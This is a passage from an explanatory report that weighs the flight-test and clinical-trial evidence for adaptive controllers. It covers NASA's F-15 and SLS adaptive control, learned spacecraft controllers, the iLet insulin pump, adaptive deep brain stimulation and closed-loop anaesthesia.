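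Learning was also slow. With the stabilator frozen at trim, pilot A noticed that the aircraft handled much better after about 30 seconds of formation flying, and recordings show that the weights changed at that time. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues write in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that learning on an aircraft must produce results in as little as a few seconds. Half a minute is acceptable at 20,000 feet when the pilot can return the aircraft to a safe state, but it would be too long just after take-off.

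Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, cites these oscillations as an example of unpredictable interaction between people and adaptive controllers, and warns that incorrect learning is worse than no learning. On the F-15, some of the learning was useful and some was harmful in the same flight, so a single measure of whether adaptation worked would have hidden the harmful part.

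### Better stability, but weights that kept moving

Adaptation did better when the aircraft became less stable. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how far the gain of the pitch control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable. Converted from decibels to percentages, the results are:

| Canard setting (1 is normal) | Fall in gain tolerated, adaptation off | Fall in gain tolerated, adaptation on |
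|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown |

As the failure became worse, the margin shrank steadily without adaptation but stayed at 41% or more with it. This is the strongest evidence from the programme that adaptation can make a damaged aircraft safer, and it doesn't depend on a pilot's opinion. However, Bosworth had to treat the weights as constant to calculate the margins.

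The weights were not really constant. At the −1.5 setting, the pilot twice moved the stick back and forth at steadily increasing frequency, without resetting the network in between. The weights kept changing, and one reached its limit. After the second run, as in the worked example of parameter drift, the aircraft matched the ideal model more closely, but the gain of the loop had risen and its margin against fast oscillations had fallen. Bosworth warned that further adaptation might eventually set the airframe vibrating. The F-15's software measured tracking error but not stability margin, so it would not have responded to the loss of margin until oscillations began.

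Bosworth noted that normal flying wouldn't include such rapid stick movements, but that gusts or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar effect. The weight limits bounded the change, but they also limited how much damage the controller could correct. In formation flight with the frozen stabilator, one of the pitch weights usually reached its limit, which may have prevented better tracking.

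### A redesign, tested on a known failure

Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* why NASA then changed how the network learned. In the old design, the output of the PID feedback was one of the network's inputs. That output and the error that drove the learning usually had the same sign, so their product pushed the weight in only one direction. The gain in the worked example could only rise, for much the same reason. A delay of 50 to 63 milliseconds between the research computer and the flight computers also created tracking errors that no weight could remove, and the weight kept growing in response until it caused oscillations.

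The new version used the pilot's command, filtered through the ideal model, instead of the PID output. It also learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres and let unused weights decay. The old design had a separate dead zone for each weight, so some weights could learn while others stayed still. The new version used a single dead zone for each direction of motion, set at 2 degrees per second for roll.

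With the left stabilator frozen at trim, the largest roll error in a series of banking manoeuvres was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, about the same or worse with the old network, and 7 with the new one. The average handling score for holding formation was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the old network and 3 with the new one. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive score would need more pilot ratings.

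The improvement is real, but it came on a failure that the engineers had already studied in detail. They knew which weights had caused trouble and could test their corrections against recorded flight data. The result is good evidence for a frozen stabilator but much weaker evidence for an unexpected failure. Bomben and colleagues had earlier concluded that the amount of tuning needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

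The canard failures were also milder in flight than in the simulator, so adaptation had less to improve. In early simulations, a fixed controller with high gain had coped well with failures, and the network had played only a minor role. The designers had to reduce that gain to avoid exciting vibrations in the airframe. They therefore could not use the best fixed controller on the real aircraft, which is partly why the network became more important.

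### Guided bombs and learned dogfighters

Guided bombs may be the closest adaptive flight control has come to routine use. In 2006 Boeing engineers reported flight tests of an adaptive autopilot on precision-guided munitions, and the company later put one into production for the laser-guided version of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, an ordinary bomb fitted with steerable fins and a guidance system. The adaptive part corrects an existing autopilot, so engineers don't have to redesign that autopilot whenever a new sensor or bomb body changes the aerodynamics.

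In some ways, a bomb is an easier case for adaptive control than a fighter. Nobody is on board, so the controller can't get into an oscillation with a pilot. Each bomb starts from its factory settings and flies for about a minute, so slow parameter drift would have little time to develop. But if the autopilot fails, the bomb may miss its target and hit people nearby. A success rate measured on a test range doesn't cover every wind, release condition and sensor fault.

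The tests of the X-62A, a modified F-16, were of a different kind, although news reports often describe it as an aircraft that learns. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force flew it 21 times with software agents, some trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. In September 2023, agents flew it in dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit, ready to take over.

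The agents changed a great deal between flights but stayed fixed during each one. Over the 21 flights, the team altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, and it could retrain an agent on the ground and load the new version. The flights therefore can't be counted as 21 tests of one design, because a late version might have fixed an early fault and introduced a new one.

DARPA's Learning Introspective Control programme aims to develop controllers that adapt during use. Its test robots and boat can usually stop if the controller goes wrong, but an aircraft in flight can't.

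### One adjustable gain on a very large rocket

NASA took a more conservative approach with the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket of its Artemis Moon programme. A conventional gain-scheduled controller steers the rocket by swivelling its engine nozzles. On top of it, a function called adaptive augmenting control adjusts one overall gain for each axis of rotation. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe the version that flew. In simplified form, it works out:

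k = 1 + a × (tracking error) − b × (rapid oscillation in the steering commands)

The software limits this value to a fixed range, smooths it, and multiplies the main part of the conventional controller's command by the result. If the rocket responds too sluggishly, the first term raises the gain. If bending of the rocket or sloshing of its propellant makes the commands oscillate quickly, the second term lowers the gain. When neither problem occurs, k returns to 1 and the rocket flies on its conventional controller.

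To take invented numbers, suppose the tracking term is 0.3 and there is no rapid oscillation. The gain rises towards 1.3, then falls back towards 1 once the rocket is responding normally. If rapid oscillation makes the second term 0.4 while tracking is good, the gain falls towards 0.6. The effect of past errors and oscillation on the gain soon fades, unlike in the F-15, whose weights retained much of the learning from earlier manoeuvres. Recent inputs are therefore enough to predict the rocket controller's behaviour, so it arguably isn't adaptive under the York definition, though it meets the FAA/NASA one.

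*Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) gives the limits on k as 0.5 and 2. These match the usual safety margin, since NASA normally requires that a rocket's gain can halve or double before control becomes unstable. However, a rocket with only the minimum margin would have none left once k reached either limit. NASA therefore calculated how much a continually changing gain could vary before it destabilised a normal rocket.

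Past losses are part of the case for adding this function. VanZwieten and colleagues list three rockets that a similar function might have saved: a Pegasus XL in 1994, a Conestoga in 1995 and a Delta III in 1998. All three were lost after errors in the models used to design their control systems. The Conestoga's designers had the wrong frequency for one of its bending vibrations, and the controller used up its limited supply of hydraulic fluid responding to the resulting oscillation. Lowering the gain is a plausible remedy, but there is no way to confirm that it would have saved that rocket.

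### Rehearsing a rocket launch on a fighter

In 2013 NASA tested the rocket's control software on an F/A-18. Only the adaptive part of the autopilot had not flown before. Engineers programmed the aircraft to respond in pitch as slowly as the much heavier rocket would, and flew it through 95 trajectories resembling parts of a launch. Some runs represented a normal ascent, in which the gain should hardly change, and others introduced severe errors. According to NASA (2015), the adaptive part makes the fixed controller more robust.

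*In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues, describes flights in which the team deliberately made one of the aircraft's own structural vibrations unstable and used the adaptive controller to suppress it. This is better evidence than a test with a vibration that exists only in software, because the structure physically bends and the sensors measure the motion. In other runs, pilots steered by hand with adaptation active so that engineers could look for the kind of oscillation that had troubled the F-15.

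The F/A-18 differed from the rocket in size, shape and structure, so the tests could show how the software behaved but not whether NASA's model of the rocket was right. The software for the first launch also differed from the version tested, because it included changes to the adaptive part that a two-year NASA review, which ended in 2016, had recommended.

Ordinary simulation was not enough for that review. Engineers usually test a launch controller by running thousands of simulated ascents with random variations in wind, mass and thrust. The conventional controller handled nearly all of these variations by itself, so the adaptive gain was hardly needed. The reviewers added cases far outside the expected range. They also used a detailed simulation to measure how much the gain could change before control failed. Adaptation increased that margin by an average of 5 decibels, a factor of about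 1.8. After some changes to the design, they developed a stability proof for the part that raises the gain. They knew of no equivalent proof for the part that lowers it, so they used an approximate method based on the frequencies of the oscillations. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall acknowledge that there could be failures nobody had identified.

### What the gain did on Artemis I

The SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. The adaptive controller was active from lift-off until the main engines shut down about eight minutes later. For most of the ascent, each gain stayed between 0.9 and 1.1. The main exception was the yaw gain between 110 and 130 seconds after lift-off, when the two solid-fuel boosters were burning out and their thrust was unlikely to match exactly. NASA had expected the controller to respond then, and the gain stayed well within the range its simulations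 had predicted.

The roll gain was more active in flight than in the simulations. Engineers traced this to friction in the bearings of the swivelling engines, and when they added friction to the model, the simulated gain became more active too. The discrepancy was harmless, but the effect of the friction became clear only in flight. *Independent Verification and Validation for Artemis I Ascent Integrated Flight Performance Simulation* describes a wider comparison, in which NASA updated several preflight simulations with launch-day conditions and checked them against the flight data.

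*NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch* (Sloss, 2023) reports that early reviews of the Artemis I data found no faults in the rocket's hardware or software, so the adaptive controller had little to correct. The flight is good evidence that the controller can operate during a normal launch without interfering, but the evidence that it could save an abnormal one still comes from F/A-18 tests and simulation. NASA was also testing new software releases by early 2023, so the Artemis I result applies to later flights only to the extent that the controller and the rocket remain the same.

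### Trained on the ground, used in orbit

Two spacecraft tests in 2025 gave learned controllers much more authority, though neither controller learned in orbit.

On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory used reinforcement learning to control an Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station by blowing air. The laboratory had trained a neural network in simulation, varying the robot's target positions and mass distribution between runs. On the station, the network replaced Astrobee's standard control of both position and orientation. By varying the mass distribution, the laboratory aimed to produce one fixed controller that could work on a range of robots, which is closer to robust control than to adaptation.

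On 30 October 2025, a team at the University of Würzburg tested a learned controller on InnoCube, a satellite small enough to carry by hand. The team had trained the controller in a simulation on the ground before sending it to the satellite. The controller turned the satellite to a chosen orientation by changing the speed of its reaction wheels, small flywheels that make the satellite rotate in the opposite direction. The first test took place during a nine-minute pass, and the team later repeated the manoeuvre successfully.

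Both tests show that a controller trained in simulation can work on real hardware in weightlessness, which is hard to reproduce on Earth for more than a few seconds. However, fixed controllers have performed the same tasks on many spacecraft. The Würzburg team mainly hopes to avoid tuning a controller by hand for each new satellite. Neither test shows how a controller that kept learning would respond after a wheel or a fan began to fail.

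### Authority, conditions and the missing emergency

The tests differ in how much they allowed to change in flight, how much the controller could do, and how many conditions it met.

| Test | What changed during flight | Authority | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-36, 1998 | A neural network's correction | Control surfaces of a small, remotely piloted aircraft | Two flights |
| F-15, from 2006 | 23 weights in the first version | A limited correction, with automatic disconnection | Simulated failures, rated mainly at one altitude and speed |
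| F/A-18, 2013 | The overall gain | Half to double the normal gain | 95 imitation launches, normal and abnormal |
| Artemis I, 2022 | One overall gain per axis | A fixed range around the normal gain | One normal launch |
| X-62A, 2022–23 | Nothing in the trained agent | Combat manoeuvres, with safety pilots | 21 flights with changing software |
| Astrobee, 2025 | Nothing | Position and orientation | Short moves inside the station |
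| InnoCube, 2025 | Nothing | Orientation | Short turns in orbit |

Frozen controllers had the widest authority, and they were tested on a small satellite, an indoor robot and an aircraft with people ready to take over. NASA gave much less authority to the controllers that adapted on the F-15 and the SLS. A failure on the SLS would have the worst consequences, and the adaptive part of its controller is also the simplest. This caution is sensible, but the limits that make a test safe also reduce what adaptation can correct. If damage cut a rocket's steering force to a third, a gain that can only double would not fully restore its response.

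Flight tests are also too few to rule out rare failures. Even 95 independent runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%, and engineers chose the F/A-18 scenarios, so those runs were not independent samples of real launches. Such tests are useful for finding problems that the models missed, such as the oscillations on the F-15 and the bearing friction on Artemis I.

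Test engineers have to choose failures that the aircraft can survive with adaptation switched off, because the pilot may need to switch it off. On the F-15, NASA first tried each destabilising setting without adaptation. It ruled out freezing the stabilator more than four degrees from trim, because a sudden return to the normal controls would have jolted the aircraft too hard. The failures were therefore mild enough that pilots could often manage without adaptation, and the engineers found it hard to tell how much the adaptive network contributed.

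Battle damage might leave an aircraft that no fixed controller could fly, and this is the case where the armed forces most want adaptation. It could also change the aircraft's lift, balance and structural strength at once, whereas the F-15's failures changed only the commands to undamaged control surfaces. Engineers could test more severe damage on uncrewed aircraft they are prepared to lose, as long as they also test the same damage in flight with a good fixed controller for comparison.

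## Clinical trials of adaptive medical devices

Medicine is the only one of the four fields in which researchers have compared adaptive controllers with the alternatives in randomised trials. Researchers assign patients to devices at random, so the groups should differ only by chance and by the treatment. An insulin trial can also enrol hundreds of patients, with the controller learning separately from each one. The trial therefore tests the same learning rule on many different patients, which NASA could not do with a single F-15.

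The best trial evidence on devices that actually learn comes from insulin pumps.

### How the iLet learns its user's needs

The iLet bionic pancreas, from the US company Beta Bionics, is a clear example of adaptive control in everyday use. It connects an insulin pump to a glucose sensor. Other automated pumps typically start from settings a clinician has chosen, but the iLet needs only the user's body weight. It then assumes a need of 0.6 units of insulin per kilogram per day, according to *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems*. That is 42 units for a 70-kilogram adult. Many people need much more or much less, so the device has to correct its estimate from the glucose record.

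The summary that the FDA (2023) published when it cleared the iLet's software describes three controllers running side by side:

1. The basal controller learns how much background insulin the user needs between meals.
2. The correction controller adds insulin when the background supply isn't enough.
3. The meal controller gives a dose when the user announces a meal.

The iLet calculates an insulin dose every five minutes. The user announces breakfast, lunch or dinner and describes it as usual, more than usual or less than usual, without counting carbohydrates. The iLet learns a dose for each kind of announcement, delivers about 75% of it at once, and then adjusts later insulin based on glucose readings. Users can choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, but they can't change a dose or order an extra one.

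The iLet adjusts its insulin doses within fixed limits. The background flow can't exceed 11.5 units an hour, a meal dose can't exceed 24 units, and a single automatic correction based on the sensor can't exceed 3 units. Several corrections can still add up to more than 3 units, so to avoid giving too many, the iLet also has to estimate how much earlier insulin is still active. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* explains that the device makes this estimate with a fixed model, in which insulin in the blood always peaks 65 minutes after a dose. The device therefore doesn't learn how quickly its user absorbs insulin, although it does learn how much the user needs.

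Learning also makes the device depend on the user's habits staying consistent. Suppose the iLet has learned a dose of 8 units for a user's usual breakfast. It delivers 6 units as soon as the user announces the meal. If the user starts eating half as much but still announces "usual", the meal needs only 4 units, and the iLet has already delivered 2 too many. Those 2 units would lower glucose by an extra 100 mg/dL in the more sensitive person from the earlier dosing example. The iLet can then compensate only by cutting the background flow of insulin.

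A change of insulin can cause a larger error. U200 insulin is twice as concentrated as the standard U100, so the same volume contains twice the dose. An iLet that had learned to give 40 units a day would give 80. *Practical considerations* therefore calls it vital to erase everything the device has learned before the switch, and tells users to enter half their real weight afterwards. A conventional pump also needs new settings, but the clinician can see the old ones.

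### The iLet's main trial

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reported the trial that supported the FDA's decision. In 2021, researchers at 16 US centres enrolled 326 people aged 6 to 79 who had type 1 diabetes and had used insulin for at least a year. They assigned 219 to the iLet and 107 to standard care for 13 weeks. People in the standard-care group kept their usual treatment and wore a continuous glucose sensor. About 30% of them already used a partly automated pump, which made the comparison tougher than one with injections alone.

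The main outcome was glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months.

| Outcome | iLet | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c, start and 13 weeks | 7.9%, then 7.3% | 7.7%, then 7.7% |
| Time with glucose at 70–180 mg/dL, before and during the trial | 51%, then 65% | 51%, then 54% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dL, before and during the trial | 0.2%, then 0.3% | 0.2%, then 0.2% |
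| Episodes of severe low glucose | 10, in 10 people | 3, in 2 people |
| The same, per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| Ketoacidosis | None | None |
| Unscheduled visits | 64 | 12 |

After adjustment for baseline differences, HbA1c was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet, and glucose stayed in the target range for about 2.6 hours longer each day. The improvement appeared within four weeks and held steady. These results are strong evidence that the iLet improves glucose control on average.

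The evidence on low glucose depends on the measure used. The researchers decided in advance that the iLet would pass if it added less than 1 percentage point to the time participants spent below 54 mg/dL. That allowance was generous, since 1% of a day is 14 minutes and participants started at about 3 minutes. But the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was an increase of only 0.04 points, or about half a minute a day.

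Severe low glucose, which leaves a person too confused to treat it without help, is rarer and matters more. The rate was higher with the iLet, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (P = 0.39). A rough calculation from the 13 episodes gives a 95% range of 0.4 to about 9 times the standard-care rate, so the trial doesn't rule out that the device prevents more than half of severe lows or that it causes several times as many. Russell and colleagues point out that both rates were below the 24.1 per 100 person-years in a US diabetes registry, but this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison because people who join a trial may differ from those in a registry.

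The sensors recorded less prolonged high glucose with the iLet than with standard care, although the iLet group had 214 reported episodes of high glucose and the standard-care group had 2. The doctors monitoring the trial attributed nearly all of the 214 to failures of the infusion set, the tube and soft needle that carry insulin under the skin. The trial's rules required only the iLet group to report such failures, so the two counts aren't comparable.

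A blocked tube can still be dangerous, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. No one in the table's two groups developed ketoacidosis, but the FDA's summary, which covers all 440 participants, reports two cases in people using the iLet, both after infusion-set failures. These two people were probably in another group of adults, who used the iLet with a faster insulin and whose results Russell and colleagues reported separately.

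Two children had long periods of high glucose even though the iLet was giving them as much insulin as its dose limits allowed, and doctors had to prescribe long-acting insulin as well.

The trial didn't include an iLet with its learning switched off, so it is less clear how much of the benefit came from learning. Control-IQ, a competing system, uses settings that the user enters for different times of day, which is close to gain scheduling. In its own trials, it also increased time in range by 11 percentage points compared with an ordinary pump and a sensor. The iLet's effect on HbA1c was somewhat larger, but the trials enrolled different people. Still, the iLet did about as well as Control-IQ without anyone choosing those settings, which is an advantage for patients who can't see a specialist often.

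Thirteen weeks is also short for a device that people may wear for years. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas in Patients*, pooled four randomised-trial reports, but all four covered 13 weeks and appear to be largely different analyses of the same trial.

### Insulin without meal announcements

Developers now want to remove the meal announcement too, because people often forget it or misjudge what they have eaten. This makes the controller's task harder, since injected insulin acts slowly. A system that waits for glucose to rise responds late and then has to give a lot of insulin quickly and stop in time. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, calls the detection of unannounced meals one of the most complex challenges in the field. Without announcements, every meal is also unrecorded, which is a further difficulty for adaptive controllers.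 In the earlier example, one unrecorded snack led the controller to underestimate how well insulin worked in that person.

The longest trial so far used open-source software that people with diabetes and their families began writing before companies sold automated pumps. The software responds to an unexpected rise in blood glucose with a series of small insulin doses, and reduces the background flow of insulin to compensate. This is ordinary feedback, but some versions also revise their estimate of the user's insulin sensitivity based on recent total doses.

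*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes the preliminary results of this trial, CLOSE-IT. Adults with type 1 diabetes used the software with meal announcements for 12 weeks. The trial then randomly assigned them to stop or continue announcing meals for another 12 weeks. Glucose was in range 66% of the time without announcements and 69% with them. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher without announcements. The result met the trial's criterion for showing that the simpler method was not unacceptably worse. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

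An earlier study, Pancreas4ALL, tested the same approach at a residential camp. Sixteen adolescents spent three days entering exact carbohydrate amounts, three days entering rough meal sizes and three days without announcing meals. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three modes, with no serious harm. But three days is barely long enough to look for common problems, and the adolescents were supervised.

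Lal and colleagues, who include a member of the OpenAPS open-source project, wrote in January 2026 that no company yet had clearance for a system that works without meal announcements. They also note that, unlike systems that learn from how a user announces meals, their software lets the user announce one meal and skip the next without causing it to adapt wrongly.

Many people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, which gives the controller more room for error. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes a Cambridge trial in 26 adults on dialysis, who used a fully automated system for 20 days and conventional insulin for another 20, in random order. Time in range was 53% with the automated system and 38% without it. One person had a severe episode of low blood glucose during the automated period, while the algorithm wasn't running. The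 episode is relevant to the system's safety even if engineers might not blame the algorithm, because patients are exposed to the system's interruptions too. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* sets out a larger trial of the Cambridge system, which aims to randomise 244 adults for 26 weeks, twice as long as the iLet trial.

### How a brain signal sets the stimulation level

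Electrodes for deep brain stimulation can also record brain activity. In many people with Parkinson's disease, they pick up a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, called beta activity, which tends to be strong when medication wears off and movement becomes slow and stiff. It weakens when medication or stimulation takes effect. The stimulators that makers call adaptive raise the current when this signal is strong and lower it when the signal is weak.

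Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe two ways of adjusting the current in a Medtronic stimulator in response to a brain signal. In dual-threshold mode, the clinician sets an upper and a lower threshold for the signal. The current rises while the signal is above the upper threshold, falls while it is below the lower one, and holds steady while it is between them. The rise takes about two and a half minutes and the fall about five. Single-threshold mode switches between a low and a high current in a quarter of a second, so that it can interrupt short bursts of beta activity.

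In both modes the clinician also sets the minimum and maximum current. Earlier systems could turn the current down to zero, which sometimes let symptoms return. Clinicians in the later trial chose a minimum that still gave each patient acceptable relief.

Adaptive devices can often vary the stimulation only within a small range. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) programmed adaptive stimulators for eight patients in Berlin. For those who stayed on adaptive stimulation, the range averaged 0.58 milliamps, around an earlier constant level of about 2 milliamps, so even a badly wrong signal could change the current only a little.

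### ADAPT-PD

The largest study of this technique is ADAPT-PD, reported in Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues' *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). It enrolled 68 people in North America and Europe who were already doing well on continuous stimulation.

Patients first spent about 30 days on their existing continuous settings. Clinicians then had up to 60 days to set up and adjust both adaptive modes. Patients who tolerated both modes tried each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which one was active. Those who tolerated only one used that one. Afterwards, patients could continue for about ten months.

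Of the 68 people who enrolled, only 45 reached the 30-day evaluation, and 30 of those tried both modes. Patients needed a brain signal above a minimum strength. Clinicians found it in 84%, though some centres had checked for the signal before enrolling anyone. Others dropped out for personal reasons or because the adaptive settings didn't suit them. After the evaluation, 44 of the 45 (98%) chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. They made up 65% of those who had enrolled.

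The main outcome was "good on time", the hours in a day when symptoms are under control without troublesome involuntary movements. Patients recorded it in a diary every half hour. A patient counted as a success if adaptive stimulation didn't reduce good on time by more than a set limit, and the trial's target was success in at least half of the patients. The researchers chose the final limit, a loss of two hours a day, after planning the trial. With that limit, 91% succeeded in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode.

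This criterion is lenient, because a patient could lose almost two hours a day and still count as a success. *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, Medtronic's own overview of the trial, treats a change of more than one hour a day as meaningful to patients.

The average results exceeded the trial's success criterion. Good "on" time rose by 1.3 hours a day in dual-threshold mode and 0.6 hours in single-threshold mode. But individual results varied widely. According to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026), 22 patients did better in dual-threshold mode than on continuous stimulation and 13 did worse. In single-threshold mode, 13 did better and 16 did worse.

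Those gains are also hard to attribute to the feedback itself. The trial randomized only the order of the two adaptive modes, not whether a patient got adaptive or continuous stimulation. All patients had continuous stimulation first and knew when it ended, so hope of improvement could have influenced their diaries. Clinicians also spent weeks refining the adaptive settings but did not adjust the continuous ones. Koeglsperger and colleagues say that reprogramming an ordinary stimulator tends to produce gains of about the same size. Medtronic accepts that it "cannot conclude superiority" from this trial.

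Harms were mostly mild and came early. During set-up, about a quarter of patients had involuntary movements, and slightly fewer had worsening Parkinson's symptoms. Reprogramming resolved every problem that stimulation caused during set-up except one case of insomnia. In the 30-day evaluation, 13 of the 45 patients had side effects from stimulation, none serious, and the device caused no serious harm in the longer follow-up. Koeglsperger and colleagues object that these figures lack a comparison group on continuous stimulation over the same months.

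The blinded comparisons of adaptive and conventional deep brain stimulation (DBS) are very small. *Chronic adaptive versus conventional DBS response patterns in Parkinson's disease* gave nine patients a month of each treatment in random order, without patients or assessors knowing which was in use, and found no significant difference. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024) enrolled four men and used signals chosen for each of them. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe it as a success, with patients spending less time with their most bothersome symptoms. With only four patients, the result mainly shows that the method is worth a larger trial.

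Dagostini, Rech and Fruett (2026), in *Effectiveness of Adaptive/Closed-loop Deep Brain Stimulation Compared to Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation*, pooled the trials and found no significant difference in movement scores between adaptive and conventional stimulation. Their conference abstract needs some caution because they give the number of trials as four in one sentence and at least six in another, and they treat ADAPT-PD as a randomised comparison with continuous stimulation. Still, no blinded evidence so far contradicts their conclusion that the two treatments perform about equally well on average.

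### A feedback loop that clinicians retune

The stimulator in ADAPT-PD isn't adaptive in the strict sense, because the clinician sets its thresholds and limits and they stay fixed. In dual-threshold mode, when the signal is between the two thresholds, the current depends on which one the signal crossed last, as with a thermostat.

Clinicians adjust the device's thresholds at programming visits. The Berlin patients needed an average of nearly eight such visits. At the first follow-up, the current was stuck at its minimum or maximum in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres because the signal at home didn't match the thresholds. In one patient, Busch and colleagues raised the thresholds on one side from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500. In three hemispheres, the signal drifted over several days until the thresholds no longer worked. Koeglsperger and colleagues expect clinicians to keep reassessing the thresholds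 as the disease and the medication change.

A stimulator that reset its own thresholds would make many of these visits unnecessary, and it would be adaptive in the strict sense. The Berlin results also show why that would be risky. Walking and involuntary movements can disturb the recording in a way that looks like strong beta activity. The stimulator then raises the current, which can cause more involuntary movements and disturb the recording further. Busch and colleagues found that walking disturbed one patient's signal in this way, so they used the signal from the other side of the brain, lowered the maximum current and made the device wait longer before responding. A device that learned from the disturbed signal might instead have adjusted its thresholds to fit that signal.

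The ADAPT-PD trial provides evidence about feedback from the brain and about how well a sensor works in daily life, but almost none about the safety of devices that learn.

### Closed-loop anaesthesia

Anaesthetists often use the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from brain waves. A value between 40 and 60 usually suits surgery. Higher values suggest the anaesthesia may be too light, and lower values that it is deeper than necessary. A closed-loop system reads the index and adjusts the flow of propofol, while the anaesthetist supervises.

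In the 2015 multicentre trial *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, patients under closed-loop control spent 84% of the time in the target range, compared with 80% when anaesthetists adjusted the pump by hand using the same index. The difference would be about five minutes in an operation with two hours of steady anaesthesia. The closed-loop group had fewer episodes of overly deep anaesthesia, and very few patients in either group were too lightly anaesthetised.

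In a 2024 trial of 120 children aged one to six, *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, the children under closed-loop control also spent more time in the target range and less time with anaesthesia that was too light. The system changed the propofol flow more often than the anaesthetists did. This is an advantage of a machine, which can monitor one number continuously while the anaesthetist has to look after the whole patient.

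Both trials measured how well the system controlled the index, not how well patients did. The controller also relies on the index, so if the index is inaccurate for a patient, the closed-loop system will steadily hold the wrong depth of anaesthesia and the result will count as good control. A trial would have to measure outcomes such as confusion after surgery, speed of recovery or awareness during the operation to show a benefit that patients would notice.

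Awareness during anaesthesia is too rare for trials of this size to show whether closed-loop control reduces it. If it happens to one patient in 1,000 and closed-loop control halves the risk, a trial would need roughly 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The systems in these two trials add feedback to target-controlled infusion, in which the pump relies on a model of an average patient. Changing the pump's target in response to the index is ordinary feedback and doesn't require the controller to learn anything about the individual patient.

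Bayesian control comes closer to real adaptation. It starts with the average patient's response to the drug, then revises that estimate as the individual's own response appears, giving more weight to whichever source is more certain. Suppose the average patient needs a propofol concentration of 3 micrograms per millilitre, and early readings suggest this patient needs 4. If the two figures are equally reliable, the controller will settle on 3.5 and adjust further as more readings arrive. As with the unrecorded snack, a temporary disturbance can distort the estimate. A surgeon's incision can raise the index for a few minutes, and if the controller attributes the rise to resistance to the drug, it may set a dose that is too high once the stimulation stops.

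Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, compared a Bayesian controller, a predictive controller and target-controlled infusion in patients sedated after surgery. Their study was an observational pilot, so it can't show benefit the way a randomised trial can.

### Rare failures, missing patients and later versions

Trials are good at measuring effects that occur in many participants. Almost everyone in the iLet trial had an HbA1c result, so 326 people were more than enough to measure the effect on HbA1c. But only 12 people had severe low blood sugar. If the true rates matched those in the trial, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group for 13 weeks to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference in severe low blood sugar between the groups.

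Even if an event never occurs in a trial, its true rate could be substantial. The 219 people in the main iLet group used it for about 56 person-years in total with no ketoacidosis, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 5 cases per 100 person-years, or 500 a year among 10,000 users. Two cases elsewhere in the same trial show that the true rate wasn't zero. Adverse-event reports from ordinary use can reveal rarer failures, but they lack a comparison group.

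The patients missing from a trial may be the hardest for a device to adapt to. The iLet trial required at least a year of insulin use, which excluded newly diagnosed people, who often still make some insulin and whose needs can change quickly as that supply fails. Russell and colleagues also note that participants had little low glucose at the start, so the trial couldn't show whether the iLet helps people who have a lot of it. ADAPT-PD lost a third of its patients before the evaluation, mostly for reasons that would also apply in an ordinary clinic.

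Trial length matters more for an adaptive device than for a fixed one, because an adaptive pump in its third year of use may have settings that no participant's pump reached during the trial. Results in the iLet trial were steady after the fourth week, which is reassuring about fast drift but doesn't rule out slow drift, or a bad response to pregnancy, a new medicine or kidney failure.

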